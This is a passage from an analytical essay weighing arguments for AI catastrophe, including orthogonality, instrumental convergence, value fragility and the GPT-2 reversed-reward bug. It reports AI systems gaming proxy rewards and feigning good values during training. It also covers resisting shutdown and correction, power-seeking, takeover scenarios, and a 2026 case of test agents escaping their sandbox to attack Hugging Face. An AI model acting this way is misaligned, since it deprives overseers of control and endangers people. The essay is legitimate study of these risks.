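The first story, in which AI systems resent working without pay and take revenge, treats the system as a human. Vengefulness and a sense of fairness depend on particular circuits in human brains, and a machine can be highly intelligent without anything like them. The second story, in which a system carries on with its task until it wipes out humanity, never realising that people wanted something else, treats the system as a mindless machine. But a system good enough at predicting the world to be dangerous would also know what its operators meant. Yudkowsky and Soares worry more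 that it won't care, like the indifferent manager in the poisoned river example, than that it will make a mistake.

Their main illustration is the chess computer Deep Blue. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, had said in 1989 that no machine would ever beat him because machines lacked intuition and imagination. In 1996 Deep Blue gave up a pawn against him in a move he called "wonderful and extremely human", and a year later it beat him in a match. It found strong moves by searching through enormous numbers of positions, without the love of chess or the wish to prove itself that a human player would have needed.

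Carlsmith uses an example to distinguish understanding good behaviour from caring about it. Suppose someone trains a group of clever agents to get bananas in a setting where they have to understand people to succeed. The agents might come to know exactly what people mean by good behaviour, and might behave well whenever someone rewarded them with bananas, but they would still pursue only bananas for their own sake.

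This distinction greatly weakens one common reassurance. Today's language models usually grasp what a vague instruction means. That is evidence about their understanding, not their goals, though it makes the old fear of a machine that takes every order literally look dated. The argument against fearing a resentful machine is less secure. It holds for a system like Deep Blue, but a system trained on human writing learns from text that contains a great deal of resentment.

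### Choosing actions for their outcomes

Yudkowsky explains that a system steers towards an outcome, and in this sense has goals, when the outcome is easier to predict than the route to it. He gives the example of a passenger whose friend is driving her to the airport in a strange city. She can't predict which way the friend will turn at each junction, but she can predict that they will arrive at the airport. They would still get there if the friend lived somewhere else and every turn were different.

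People commonly give three reasons for expecting advanced AI to be like this. Customers will pay for systems that can take an objective and work out the steps themselves. Training may produce goal-seeking systems even when nobody intends it. And an agent with inconsistent preferences has a reason to make them consistent. If it prefers apples to pears, pears to oranges and oranges to apples, it will pay a little for each swap and end up with the fruit it started with and less money.

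Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that the reasons for expecting goal-directed AI may be reasons to expect different things, all of which people call goal-directedness. The frightening version is *utility maximization*, which means always doing whatever best serves one consistent ranking of outcomes. A maximizer whose goal needs resources has a reason to control anything that could help achieve that goal. But no physical system can fully maximize utility, because the calculations are too hard, so real systems lie on a spectrum. The spectrum runs from a thermostat, to a thermostat that also opens the windows, to a system that renovates the house, funds research into insulation and builds a mining empire, all to keep the room at 68 degrees.

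A system could be very useful without being far along this spectrum. Grace imagines a household robot made of a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north when it is in the hallway. It would reliably tidy the house, but it would not look for new and strange ways to do so, and nothing in it would push it to become more consistent. AI Impacts gives the example of horses, which have goals of a sort and are probably worth more to their owners than horses that single-mindedly pursued one aim would be.

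Grace also doubts that the pressures towards full maximization are strong. If maximizers tend to do damage whenever someone specifies their goals slightly wrongly, buyers will have reason to prefer milder systems, just as many employers prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in ways nobody foresaw. She concedes that the market would still produce more agency than is good for society, because some of the damage falls on people other than the buyer. She also argues that an agent that tries to become consistent may not succeed. Her example is an agent that prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes rates oranges above pears and sometimes below, and decides to value them equally, but its preferences are still circular.

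One reply is to argue without assuming utility maximization. Carlsmith does this deliberately, assuming only that a system plans towards objectives using a good model of the world, as people do. This weaker premise is much easier to believe, but it also gives less reason to expect that a system will take every opportunity to gain power. Carlsmith himself lists this step among the places where the argument's abstractions are most likely to mislead.

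In 2022 Grace could describe a future in which most demand was for systems that turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about in the world. By late 2026 companies were selling agents that carry out long tasks, so that objection mostly no longer applies. Her more basic point still holds, because an agent can book flights and write software for hours without a goal that extends past the end of the job.

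### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Yudkowsky supports it by picturing all possible minds as a huge map on which humans occupy a tiny circle. He suggests that two AI designs might have less in common with each other than a person has with a petunia.

Some moral realists disagree. They hold that there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks, and they can argue that a very intelligent system would discover these facts, as it would those of mathematics, and then act on them. The step from discovering moral facts to acting on them depends on *moral internalism*, the view that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be right without being at least somewhat motivated to do it. Yudkowsky listed the falsity of moral internalism as part of the orthogonality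 thesis when he challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which of his claims Caplan denied. Caplan (2016) agreed that AI systems are not "automatically nice", but found the other formulations too full of jargon to be sure whether he agreed with them.

Bostrom replies partly by defining intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. Even if true moral understanding always brings motivation, a system could lack that understanding and still be excellent at chemistry, finance and deception, the skills that would make it dangerous. Yudkowsky adds that being able to change one's goals is not a reason to change them. He would refuse a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he now prefers that people not die. Similarly, a system that pursued paperclips would have no reason to make itself pursue kindness instead, since the result would be fewer paperclips.

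A moral realist may fairly object that this last step assumes what it should prove, because on her view moral knowledge gives an agent a new reason. But this would prevent catastrophe only if moral facts exist, a capable system finds them before it does anything drastic, they motivate every kind of mind, and they favour keeping humans alive and in control. It would be rash to rely on all four conditions being met.

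The orthogonality thesis is probably the most secure of the five premises, but it proves very little alone. It concerns which minds could exist, while the danger depends on which minds engineers will build, and engineers do not choose among possible minds at random. Yudkowsky himself warns against predicting what AI systems in general will want. He describes the task as picking out one particular system that people have reason to expect will have good effects.

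### What training instils

Whether engineers can do that job is the subject of the third premise. Carlsmith divides the difficulty into two problems.

The first is that developers usually train on a proxy objective. One group rewarded an AI system for hitting green blocks along the course of a boat race, and it learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Another group trained a system to grasp an object, with people judging its attempts, and it learned to place its hand so that it only appeared to grasp the object. Each of these problems is easy to fix once someone notices it. But developers want advanced AI partly because it finds solutions they would not have thought of, which also means they can't foresee all the ways it might satisfy a proxy.

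The second problem would remain even with a perfect measure of success. Training searches for a system that scores well, but it does not directly control why the system scores well. This is how the game-playing agent came to run right instead of seeking the coin. Evolution similarly selected people for passing on their genes, but they ended up wanting sex, status and safety, and many now use birth control. In an early experiment by Ackley and Littman, simulated creatures evolved in a world where trees hid them from predators. The creatures became so attached to trees that, once past reproductive age, they would starve rather than leave the trees.

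Carlsmith gives several reasons to expect more cases like these. A stand-in for the intended goal may be simpler to learn and may give quicker feedback. More troublingly, if a system understands its own situation, many different goals would give it a reason to behave well during training, because good behaviour leads to deployment and deployment brings influence. Developers could then learn little about its goal from good scores. But the system that performs best might be the one whose goal is what the developers are measuring. Researchers can also search for inputs that expose bad goals, and may learn to read goals from a network's internal workings. Carlsmith calls the frequency of these failures an open empirical question.

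Grace thinks that imitation may solve most of the problem, because a system trained on examples of human values should end up with values close to human ones. People also learn their values largely from examples, and the differences between them presumably arise in much the same way as an AI system's errors would, so those errors might be no larger than the ordinary differences between people. More data would make the errors smaller still. She makes an exception for a system that understands it is in training and only pretends to have the right values, because its real goals could be almost anything.

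This is a serious objection to any argument that treats an AI system's goals as a random draw from the space of possible minds, because a system that has learned from billions of human sentences is not one. But imitation copies behaviour, and two systems with different goals can behave alike in every situation that the examples cover. Developers also usually go on to reward systems for completing tasks, which brings back both of Carlsmith's problems. The objection is therefore more convincing for systems that owe their abilities mainly to copying people than for those that learn mainly by trial and error. Even where it is convincing, it only helps if nearly human values are good enough.

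### Resources and staying in operation

The fourth premise generalizes the case of the coffee-fetching robot, which resists being switched off only so that it can finish its errand. Carlsmith, following Bostrom and Omohundro, lists five things that would help with most goals: staying in existence, keeping one's present objectives, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. He suggests thinking of power as having many options, since an agent with more options is more likely to find one that achieves its goal.

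OpenAI saw a simple version of this when it trained two teams of AI players at hide and seek. It rewarded the players only for staying hidden or finding the others, not for controlling objects. The hiders learned to barricade their room with blocks, the seekers learned to climb over with ramps, and the hiders then learned to take the ramps first and lock them away. The experiment shows that such behaviour can arise, but not how hard it is to prevent, because the researchers had not tried to discourage it and the players' world was small and artificial.

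A larger example came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing more than a thousand agents on cybersecurity tasks, some of which had no legitimate solution. Hundreds of the agents broke out of their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Ajeya Cotra, who helped to investigate, said that the agents had also worked hard to get better internet access because it might be useful to the group, without specifying how it would help them cheat. This is much closer to what Omohundro predicted than the hide and seek example is. However, the agents' goal seems to have been a good test result rather than lasting power over anyone.

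Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that may have exceptions. For example, a system that runs an electricity grid might have a faulty objective that leads it to supply town A and cut off town B during certain storms, without ever considering whether to break into other computers or resist its operators. Training might produce many such systems, since developers will penalize any grab for power they can see. Carlsmith hopes it will but has doubts, because such a system would understand that more power would serve its objective and would have to disregard that fact every time it made a plan.

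#### How strong is the tendency?

The usefulness of options implies less than it may seem to, because a choice can be useful for more goals than any other and still be one that hardly any agents make. Suppose an agent must choose a corridor and then one of the rooms along it, and its preferences among the rooms are random. If one corridor has three rooms and the other has one, the agent will choose the corridor with three rooms three times in four, since each of the four rooms is equally likely to be its favourite. If there are instead 100 corridors with three rooms each and one with four, the corridor with four rooms is still the most likely single choice, but the agent will take it only 4 times in 304, or about 1.3% of the time.

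In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to study what a rational agent with randomly selected desires would tend to choose. He found biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that leave more options open later. He did not find biases towards the other means on Bostrom's list, and he concluded that the results at best weakly support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

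Defenders can answer that developers don't select goals at random but train systems to finish long and varied tasks, and that money, computing power and uninterrupted running time help with nearly all of these. This is a good answer, but it replaces a claim about most possible goals with a claim about what training produces. The fourth premise then depends on the same uncertain facts as the third.

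#### People who don't seek power

Most people have goals and make plans, but few try to rule the world. Grace says she would like some good romance and control of the universe might even help, but getting it would take so many resources and be so difficult that the idea is laughable. Carlsmith replies that what people do depends on their circumstances, since hardly anyone sets out to found a billion-dollar company but almost anyone would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars.

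Their underlying disagreement is about whether a system would gain enough from seizing control to justify the risk of failing. Suppose a system scores 90 on its own goal if it cooperates with people, 100 if it seizes control, and 0 if it tries and fails. It should try only if its chance of success is above 90%. If success scored 10,000 instead, because it could use almost unlimited resources for its goal, a 1% chance would be enough. So a system with modest goals is fairly safe until it becomes very powerful, but one with unlimited goals may be dangerous long before that.

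The risk also depends on how far ahead an AI system's goals reach. A player who cares only about winning her current chess game gains nothing by saving money to improve her chess later. Grace points out that people seldom have goals that reach a hundred years ahead, so there may be little demand for AI systems that do. Carlsmith agrees that short-term goals would reduce the risk, but he expects companies and governments to want systems that can manage factories and long research programmes. He also notes that a very capable system could do a lot of harm in a short time.

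#### The evolutionary objection

Another objection is that people and animals try to stay alive because evolution selected for it, and AI systems have a different history. Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun made a version of this argument in 2019, and Eric Drexler has made another. Drexler argues that evolution built every animal mind around survival, while developers select AI systems for doing tasks well, so there is no reason to expect these systems to have a built-in drive to survive.

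This is a good argument against the idea of a resentful machine, and against inferring an AI system's motives from human ones, but it doesn't apply to the coffee robot, which needs no survival drive. Carlsmith takes seriously a better version of the argument, which is that evolution never tried to produce creatures that don't seek power, whereas developers can try, and perhaps it isn't very hard. For example, people rarely consider murder as a way to solve their problems, and one explanation is that their upbringing has successfully discouraged it. Carlsmith suspects that this works largely because murder seldom serves people's goals anyway, and he expects people who live in violent and lawless places and don't mind killing to consider it more often.

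### Prevailing over human resistance

A system that wants control causes a catastrophe only if it is able to get it. Yudkowsky thinks people underestimate intelligence because the word makes them think of Einstein instead of the human species. He points out that guns are a product of intelligence, in response to the claim that intelligence is no match for a gun. He says the gap between a village idiot and Einstein fits inside a small dot on a scale that runs from an amoeba to a human.

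Grace replies that humans owe their power mostly to one another. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in 21st-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob can do more because he benefits from thousands of years of shared discoveries and lives among people who trade and cooperate. So a machine somewhat cleverer than a person should not be able to match what a whole society can do. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant scientists then alive.

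She also points out that cleverness doesn't reliably bring power within society. By her figures, a person with an IQ of 130 earns only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average intelligence. An AI system might also be at a disadvantage because it owned nothing, had no legal rights, and worked for owners who kept the proceeds and didn't trust it. And it would face people who had powerful AI tools, so the gap in ability might be smaller than a comparison with unaided humans suggests.

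These points make a sudden takeover by one slightly superhuman machine look unlikely, but they are weaker evidence against a takeover by a large population of machines. Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating with one another. She says that the outcome depends on quantity, since systems that together amounted to slightly more than one von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while systems equal to a million human civilizations probably could. AI Impacts distinguishes a quick route, in which one system becomes capable enough to destroy humanity outright, from a slow one, in which many systems gradually accumulate resources and influence. On the slow route, many of the barriers that Grace describes would last only as long as people chose to keep them, and businesses that profit from giving AI systems more access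 will have reasons to remove them.

### Why corporations have not destroyed the world

Grace ends her list by applying the same argument to corporations. A corporation pursues goals that differ slightly from those of the people around it, and nobody knows how to give it exactly the right ones. It benefits from money and influence, resists attempts to close it down, and can do things that no individual could. By this reasoning, corporations should be expected to destroy humanity. They do cause real problems, but few people expect them to end the world, so the argument seems to prove too much.

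Corporations may differ from AI systems in several ways. They consist of people, who can restrain them from within. They may also not be intelligent enough, or consistent enough in what they pursue, to cause a catastrophe. Grace argues that anyone who relies on such a difference has to build it into the argument, and she is right that the five premises leave it out.

The most convincing difference is that corporations depend on human staff. If the board of a chemical company decided to poison a continent, it would need thousands of employees to cooperate, and some of them would refuse, call a journalist or go to the police. Carlsmith notes that human abilities limit corporations and human values guide them in ways that would not apply to an organization with no humans in it. This answers the objection, but it makes the danger depend on how far AI systems can manage without human cooperation.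 A misaligned system that needs people to run its power stations and repair its hardware is in much the same position as the corporation. The comparison also supports the more modest conclusion that indifference can cause serious harm, since corporations have often caused such harm through indifference, though well short of catastrophe.

The argument multiplies the probabilities of its steps, so small disagreements about each step can become large disagreements about the conclusion. Carlsmith's original 5% corresponds to six premises with an average probability of about 61% each, given the ones before. Raising that average to 68% doubles the result to 10%. Nobody can measure any of these probabilities precisely.

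The argument depends most on its third premise, about training. If developers could reliably give systems the goals they intended, then intelligence, planning and even great power would be much less of a threat, though the developers themselves could still be one. There is good evidence that training often goes wrong in small ways, but little evidence about whether it will go wrong in ways that survive testing. The fourth and fifth premises are the least secure when stated strongly enough to imply a catastrophe. Many goals plausibly give a system some reason to gather resources, but it is much less certain that they would make a war with humanity worth fighting, or that the system would win. Grace concludes that the danger is a reasonable concern but that she can't see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely. The argument in its general form does not support a much stronger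 conclusion.

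## How far values must diverge before the result is bad

No training method will give an AI system exactly the values its developers had in mind, so safety depends largely on how much damage the errors do. Ordinary engineering might be good enough if small errors do little damage, but if any error would ruin the future, only a perfect match would be safe.

The kind of error matters as well as its size. Suppose a city uses an AI system to plan its bus routes, and residents care about speed, cost and road safety. If the engineers leave safety out of the objective, the system will accept any number of accidents to save a minute. If they include safety but give each injury only 80% of the weight residents would, the buses will be slightly faster and slightly more dangerous than residents want. If a coding error makes the system count injuries as a benefit, it will look for routes that cause them.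 In Levine's formula, these errors correspond to giving other people zero weight, too little weight and negative weight.

### The claim that value is fragile

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), the best-known case for alarm, Yudkowsky claims that unless the goals that shape the future inherit human morality reliably and in detail, the future will contain almost nothing of worth. Each of his examples removes one human value and keeps the rest. A mind without boredom might find one superb experience and replay it forever. A mind that wanted the right feelings, but did not care whether they matched anything real, might always feel that it was making discoveries and helping friends while doing neither. A mind that did not value conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky says he isn't sure such a mind is possible.

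He claims that more than one omission would be this bad, but not that every omission would. Elsewhere he compares a goal system that is 90% right to a phone number with nine of its ten digits correct, which does not connect the caller to someone 90% similar to the intended person.

Yudkowsky argues that a mind could succeed without human boredom, because the useful kind of boredom is different. Every agent has to balance trying new things against using the best thing it has found so far. An efficient agent would explore only while the search was likely to be worthwhile, and would then repeat the best option indefinitely. People want novelty for its own sake, which he considers an accident of how evolution built them.

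The wish for a rich and varied universe is a human value, and a system without it would have no reason to create such a universe. This matters even to people who find it narrow-minded to insist that the future be human. Yudkowsky says he would welcome a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't understand.

These thought experiments make it plausible that leaving out some values would be terrible if a very powerful agent pursued its remaining goals to the extreme. They give much less reason to worry about a value that is present but slightly too weak.

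### A theorem about incomplete objectives

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of an objective that omits some of what a person values. The person cares about $L$ features of the world and would like more of each, but gives a robot a proxy objective that includes only $J$ of them, where $J < L$. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can't increase one feature without reducing another. The robot changes the world step by step to increase the proxy objective, and nobody corrects it.

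A website that recommends content illustrates the model. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being extremely hard, so the designers have the system maximize only revenue and engagement quality. At first the site improves by the designers' own standards, but the improvement levels off, and eventually the site is worse than when they started. The same happens whichever two of the four features they choose.

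Their first theorem explains why. If the robot's changes settle into a final state, every feature missing from its objective will be at the lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were above that level, the robot could reduce it and use the freed resources to raise its score, so the state would not be final.

That need not be a disaster, since the lowest possible level of something may be quite tolerable. The second theorem identifies when it is one. Choose any level of true utility $u$, however low. The robot will eventually push the person's utility down to $u$ or below, whichever incomplete objective she gave it, under two conditions:

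- For every $u$, the set of states that the available resources allow and that give the person at least $u$ is *compact*. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted feature can fall low enough to do that much damage before it reaches its minimum.

Diminishing returns and some technical assumptions are enough to guarantee compactness. If each extra unit of revenue is worth less than the one before, the robot will eventually sacrifice more well-being for a unit than that unit is worth. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that disaster is not guaranteed without compactness, because one can then construct an incomplete objective that the robot can pursue forever while true utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

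### Twelve units and three goods

Omitting a value can have different effects from giving it the wrong weight. For example, suppose a system divides 12 units of resources among three goods in amounts $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the true value of the result is $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b} + \sqrt{c}$, so each good has diminishing returns.

| What the system maximizes | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
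| $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b} + \sqrt{c}$ (correct) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6.00 |
| $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b} + 0.8\sqrt{c}$ | 4.55 | 4.55 | 2.91 | 5.97 |
| $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b} + 0.1\sqrt{c}$ | 5.97 | 5.97 | 0.06 | 5.13 |
| $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$ (third good omitted) | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4.90 |

Undervaluing the third good by a fifth reduces the true value by only about half a percent, because near the best division, moving a little from one good to another gains almost as much as it loses. Omitting the good reduces the true value by 18%, which is serious but hardly a catastrophe, because people still have plenty of the other two.

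Now suppose the third good is a necessity such as food, and its value is the natural logarithm of its amount. The best division is still 4, 4, 4, now worth 5.39. A system that weights food at 0.8 still achieves 5.37. But a system that gives food no weight keeps moving it to the other goods, and the true value falls without limit because the logarithm does. The true value is about −2 when a thousandth of a unit of food is left and about −9 when a millionth is left. With a weight of just 0.01, the system would leave about 0.05 units of food, for a true value of 1.87. People would be badly off, but far better off than if the system ignored food.

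So the harm from omitting a good depends largely on how bad it is to run out of it. The theorem also relies on the assumption that goods compete for resources, so that cutting back on any one of them always frees resources for the others. This excludes the possibility that a valuable thing survives as a by-product of something the system optimizes for. A reply to the online essay *On the fragility of values* illustrates that possibility with carbon dioxide, which the modern world makes in enormous amounts even though nobody is trying to maximize it.

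The theorem also doesn't cover objectives that include every human value but weight them wrongly. The essay argues that human values are fragile mainly at the stage of defining them, and are fairly robust to wrong weights once someone has fully specified them. On this view, a machine that maximized the sum of human values and some unrelated goal would still produce a good world, so long as the other goal could outweigh only a small amount of human value.

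This is mostly convincing, but a weight that is wrong enough can be nearly as bad as an omission, as the row for 0.1 shows. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who share almost all human values but have a much weaker sense of boredom, and so replay a single peak experience with slightly different pixel colours. A small error in weight can also be harmful if the system is wrong about diminishing returns. A system that maximized $a + b + 0.99c$ would allocate nothing to the third good, because a unit of it would always be worth slightly less than a unit of the others.

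### A reward with its sign reversed

An accident at OpenAI in 2019 showed what can happen when a value has the wrong sign. Researchers were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books cheerfully. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues describe the method in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). People read an excerpt with four possible continuations and chose the most positive. A second network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions supplied a reward $r$ for any continuation. Training then pushed the model towards higher rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from the ordinary English it had started with. Ideally, the trained model would give each continuation $y$ of an excerpt $x$ the probability

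$\pi(y|x) \propto \rho(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$

where $\rho$ is the probability under the original model and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If $\beta$ is 1, and two continuations that were equally likely at first have rewards of 2 and −2, the trained model should favour the cheerful one by about 55 to 1.

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that people preferred the trained model's cheerful continuations to the original's 88% of the time. But while reorganizing the code, someone introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. The exponent in effect became $-r/\beta$, and the odds in the example became 55 to 1 in favour of the worse continuation. Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model still wrote natural English while optimizing for whatever people liked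 least. The instructions had told people to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested letting anyone rating the text halt the training, much as a Toyota worker can pull a cord to stop the production line.

Nobody at OpenAI wanted this, and there is no reason to think GPT-2 bore anyone ill will. The output was so bad partly because the reward matched people's judgments well. A system can reliably produce what people hate only if something in its training distinguishes that from what they like.

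An omission in the instructions caused a much milder failure in the same experiments. When the researchers trained a model to summarize news articles, they told the people judging its summaries to penalize inaccuracy but didn't tell them to penalize copying. The model learned to copy whole sentences 98% of the time. The researchers didn't want copied summaries, but 29 of the 30 they checked were accurate, compared with 6 of 30 from the original model.

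In the example with twelve units, reversing the sign on the third good is no worse than omitting it if the system can only withhold the good, but it is worse if the system can also spend resources on causing harm. Suppose spending $c$ units on harm subtracts $\sqrt{c}$ from the true value. A system with the wrong sign would spend 4 units on each of the other two goods and 4 on harm, for a true value of 2 + 2 − 2 = 2, compared with 4.90 for omission. But a reversed sign is easier to notice than a slightly wrong weight, and anyone who had read GPT-2's output that night would have known something was wrong.

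### People already differ in their values

Grace points out that people's values differ too, and would probably still differ after much thought. Even one person might reach different conclusions depending on accidents in the course of their thinking. So human values are a region rather than a point, and an AI system with values in that region should be no worse, on average, than other people running the future. A larger region outside it contains values that are bad but manageable. Most cruel people behave tolerably most of the time because it is in their interest, and the same incentives could restrain some AI systems, though Grace expects this to work less well as the systems become more capable.

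She also thinks that Yudkowsky's examples involve the wrong kind of mistake. Human faces are "fragile" in his sense, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a face. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, but networks trained on photographs almost never do. Leaving out boredom is likewise a mistake someone would make when writing out human values by hand, which she guesses was closer to the plan in 2009. She struggles to think of a difference small enough to survive extensive training that would still be a disaster. For example, she doubts that valuing satisfaction slightly more, relative to joy, than people do would ruin the universe.

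Soares replied that the relevant test is whether the image the system rates most face-like looks human. A network that generates faces produces images that resemble its training photographs, but searching for the image that a face detector scores highest can produce patterns that no person would recognize as a face. Grace's defenders answered that nobody uses face generators in this way. Both points seem right, and which one matters depends on the AI system. A system that acts as a typical decent person would is like the generator, while one that searches millions of plans for the highest score is like the search for the most face-like image and is much more likely to find a plan that exploits a small error in its values.

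Another reason the comparison with people is less reassuring is that human differences are tolerable partly because nobody has unlimited power to act on them. But if slight differences in values were enough to make a future worthless, this would also be true of differences between people, and most people would have reason to fear a future shaped by a well-meaning stranger almost as much as one shaped by a machine. Anyone who finds that implausible should also doubt that every small error in an AI system's values would make the future worthless.

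### Whether a slight concern for people would be enough

Even if training failed badly and a system with mostly alien goals took control, people might survive if the system cared about them a little, because keeping them alive would take a tiny share of the resources of an agent that had many stars. In a comment on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano guessed that killing everyone would gain such a system between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. The main drawback of sparing people would be a delay, because the fastest possible industrial growth would make the earth uninhabitable. Christiano guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* similarly estimates that it would probably be less than a month, and that the system would lose well under a billionth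 of the resources available in the long run.

Christiano argued that this much concern is quite likely. People care a little about creatures that have no power over them, and he thinks humanity would devote far more than a millionth of its resources to their preferences. Humans are the only example of an intelligent species and they have this trait, so he sees no good basis for being nearly certain that AI systems will have a million times less of it, especially when developers train them to imitate kind people and to act kindly. There would also be little pressure to eliminate a motive that takes almost no resources to satisfy. Another researcher, Carl Shulman, broadly agreed and added that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so it would be misleading to tell them they will almost certainly die if that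 isn't true.

Soares accepted that a trillionth of the resources might give people an enjoyable future if spent in exactly the right way, but he doubted that the system would spend it that way. There are many ways to care about the preferences of weaker creatures, and he thought most of them don't lead to anything people would want. For instance, if a system grants every wish, only the most careful people may survive their own wishes. It is also unclear what satisfying a baby's preferences would mean. A system might find something it liked better than existing people and spend its trillionth on that instead. Soares suspected that humans who met a young alien species would be tempted to improve the aliens rather than give them what they wanted.

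Christiano replied that this makes ordinary kindness sound much harder than it is. Someone who wants to help others and finds that they hate the help will usually try something else or leave them alone. Knowing that people don't want to be killed doesn't require a complete theory of what they would want after ideal reflection. During the exchange, Soares moved somewhat towards the view that a misaligned system would keep people alive but change them in ways it preferred.

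The disagreement also depends on how an agent turns concern into spending. In the example with twelve units, a weight of one millionth on the third good would give that good about half a trillionth of the resources, slightly less than Christiano's lowest figure for what people would need. If the value of every good were logarithmic, the good would get about half a millionth, which would be plenty. With no diminishing returns, it would get nothing. Christiano avoids this problem by defining kindness as the share of resources an agent would spend, but then evidence of a slight preference for human welfare isn't yet evidence of kindness in his sense.

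Other motives can also outweigh a slight concern. People spend some money on protecting animals and far more on eating them. Competition between AI systems might favour those that use no resources on people, and a war during the takeover could kill billions even if the winner would have preferred to spare them. Christiano put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50%. His argument is a good reason not to treat extinction as the certain result of misalignment, but it doesn't make a takeover acceptable, since survivors would still have lost control of their future.

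### Stopping before the maximum

If the damage comes from optimizing an imperfect objective too far, one solution is to optimize it less. Suppose the twelve units start divided 2, 2, 8, and a system whose objective omits the third good gradually moves units from it to the first two.

| Division | System's own score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 8 (start) | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| 3, 3, 6 | 3.46 | 5.91 |
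| 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 5.5, 5.5, 1 | 4.69 | 5.69 |
| 6, 6, 0 (finish) | 4.90 | 4.90 |

The system does people some good at first, and most of the harm comes at the very end. Stopping it any time before the third good fell below about 0.89 units would leave people better off than at the start. But the system's own score rises throughout, so it doesn't show when to stop.

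OpenAI's penalty for drifting away from ordinary English was a limit of this kind. When Ziegler and colleagues removed it in a test that rewarded positive sentiment, the model stopped writing sentences and produced strings of upbeat words such as "easily easily easily!". The penalty makes a system less able to exploit errors in its reward, but it also keeps the system from finding unusual solutions that really are better. And as the reversed reward showed, staying close to ordinary English doesn't prevent harm when the reward itself favors the wrong outputs.

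Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examined two other remedies. A robot that left every omitted feature unchanged could safely maximize the rest, because any gain in its score would be a real gain. But such a robot is hard to build, because it would have to protect a long list of things its designers hadn't thought to mention. The second remedy is to let a person switch the robot off or give it a new objective at regular intervals. This is useless if the robot might do anything that raises its score, because it could destroy a great deal for a tiny gain before the person could react. If the robot doesn't waste resources, the person can make steady progress by telling it each time to pursue the features she currently cares about most, relative to the resources they require. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that combining the two remedies would eventually reach the best possible state.

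Those guarantees require the robot to change the world slowly enough for her to keep up, and not to interfere when she changes its objective. Many goals would give a system reason to resist correction, and a system that does so fails the second requirement. More recently, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) discusses limits on optimization as a way to reduce the risk from misspecified objectives. It also relates the problem to one economists have long studied, in which an employer must design incentives for a worker whose actions he can't fully observe. Employers get by with imperfect incentives partly because they can revise the contract or dismiss the worker.

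How much divergence people can tolerate depends on how much power the system has and whether they can still correct it. The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, considers whether systems with quite alien motives might be safe if they reliably turned down chances to gain control over people. Its author is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that this could work, but still thinks relying on it with systems smarter than humans would be extremely dangerous.

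## Emulated human brains: whether copying a brain copies its values

The most direct way to give a machine human motives is to copy a person who already has them. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discussed three reasons why this might be safer than designing a mind from scratch. People would better understand how an emulation was likely to perform, because they already know what humans are like. The emulation would inherit human motives. It might also lead to a slower takeoff, meaning a more gradual rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

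### How far the three reasons hold

Yudkowsky's warning about imagining oneself in a machine's place concerns minds that lack human emotions, but an emulation would have them. If the emulation of a jealous man learned that his wife had remarried, the man's friends would have a fair idea of how the emulation would react, just from knowing him.

But people learn to predict each other in ordinary life, and nobody has any experience of a person who can copy himself or skip the next ten years. People are also good at hiding what they intend. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an essay from April 2026, gives two reasons to doubt that an emulation would be more trustworthy than an AI system: developers can see more of what happens inside a language model, and they will have put far more effort into testing it. The first reason is weaker than it looks, because the operators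 of an emulation could also record every simulated neuron, and in both cases the difficulty is knowing what the recordings mean. The second is stronger, since developers can put a language model through millions of trial conversations, and doing that to an emulated person would raise serious ethical problems.

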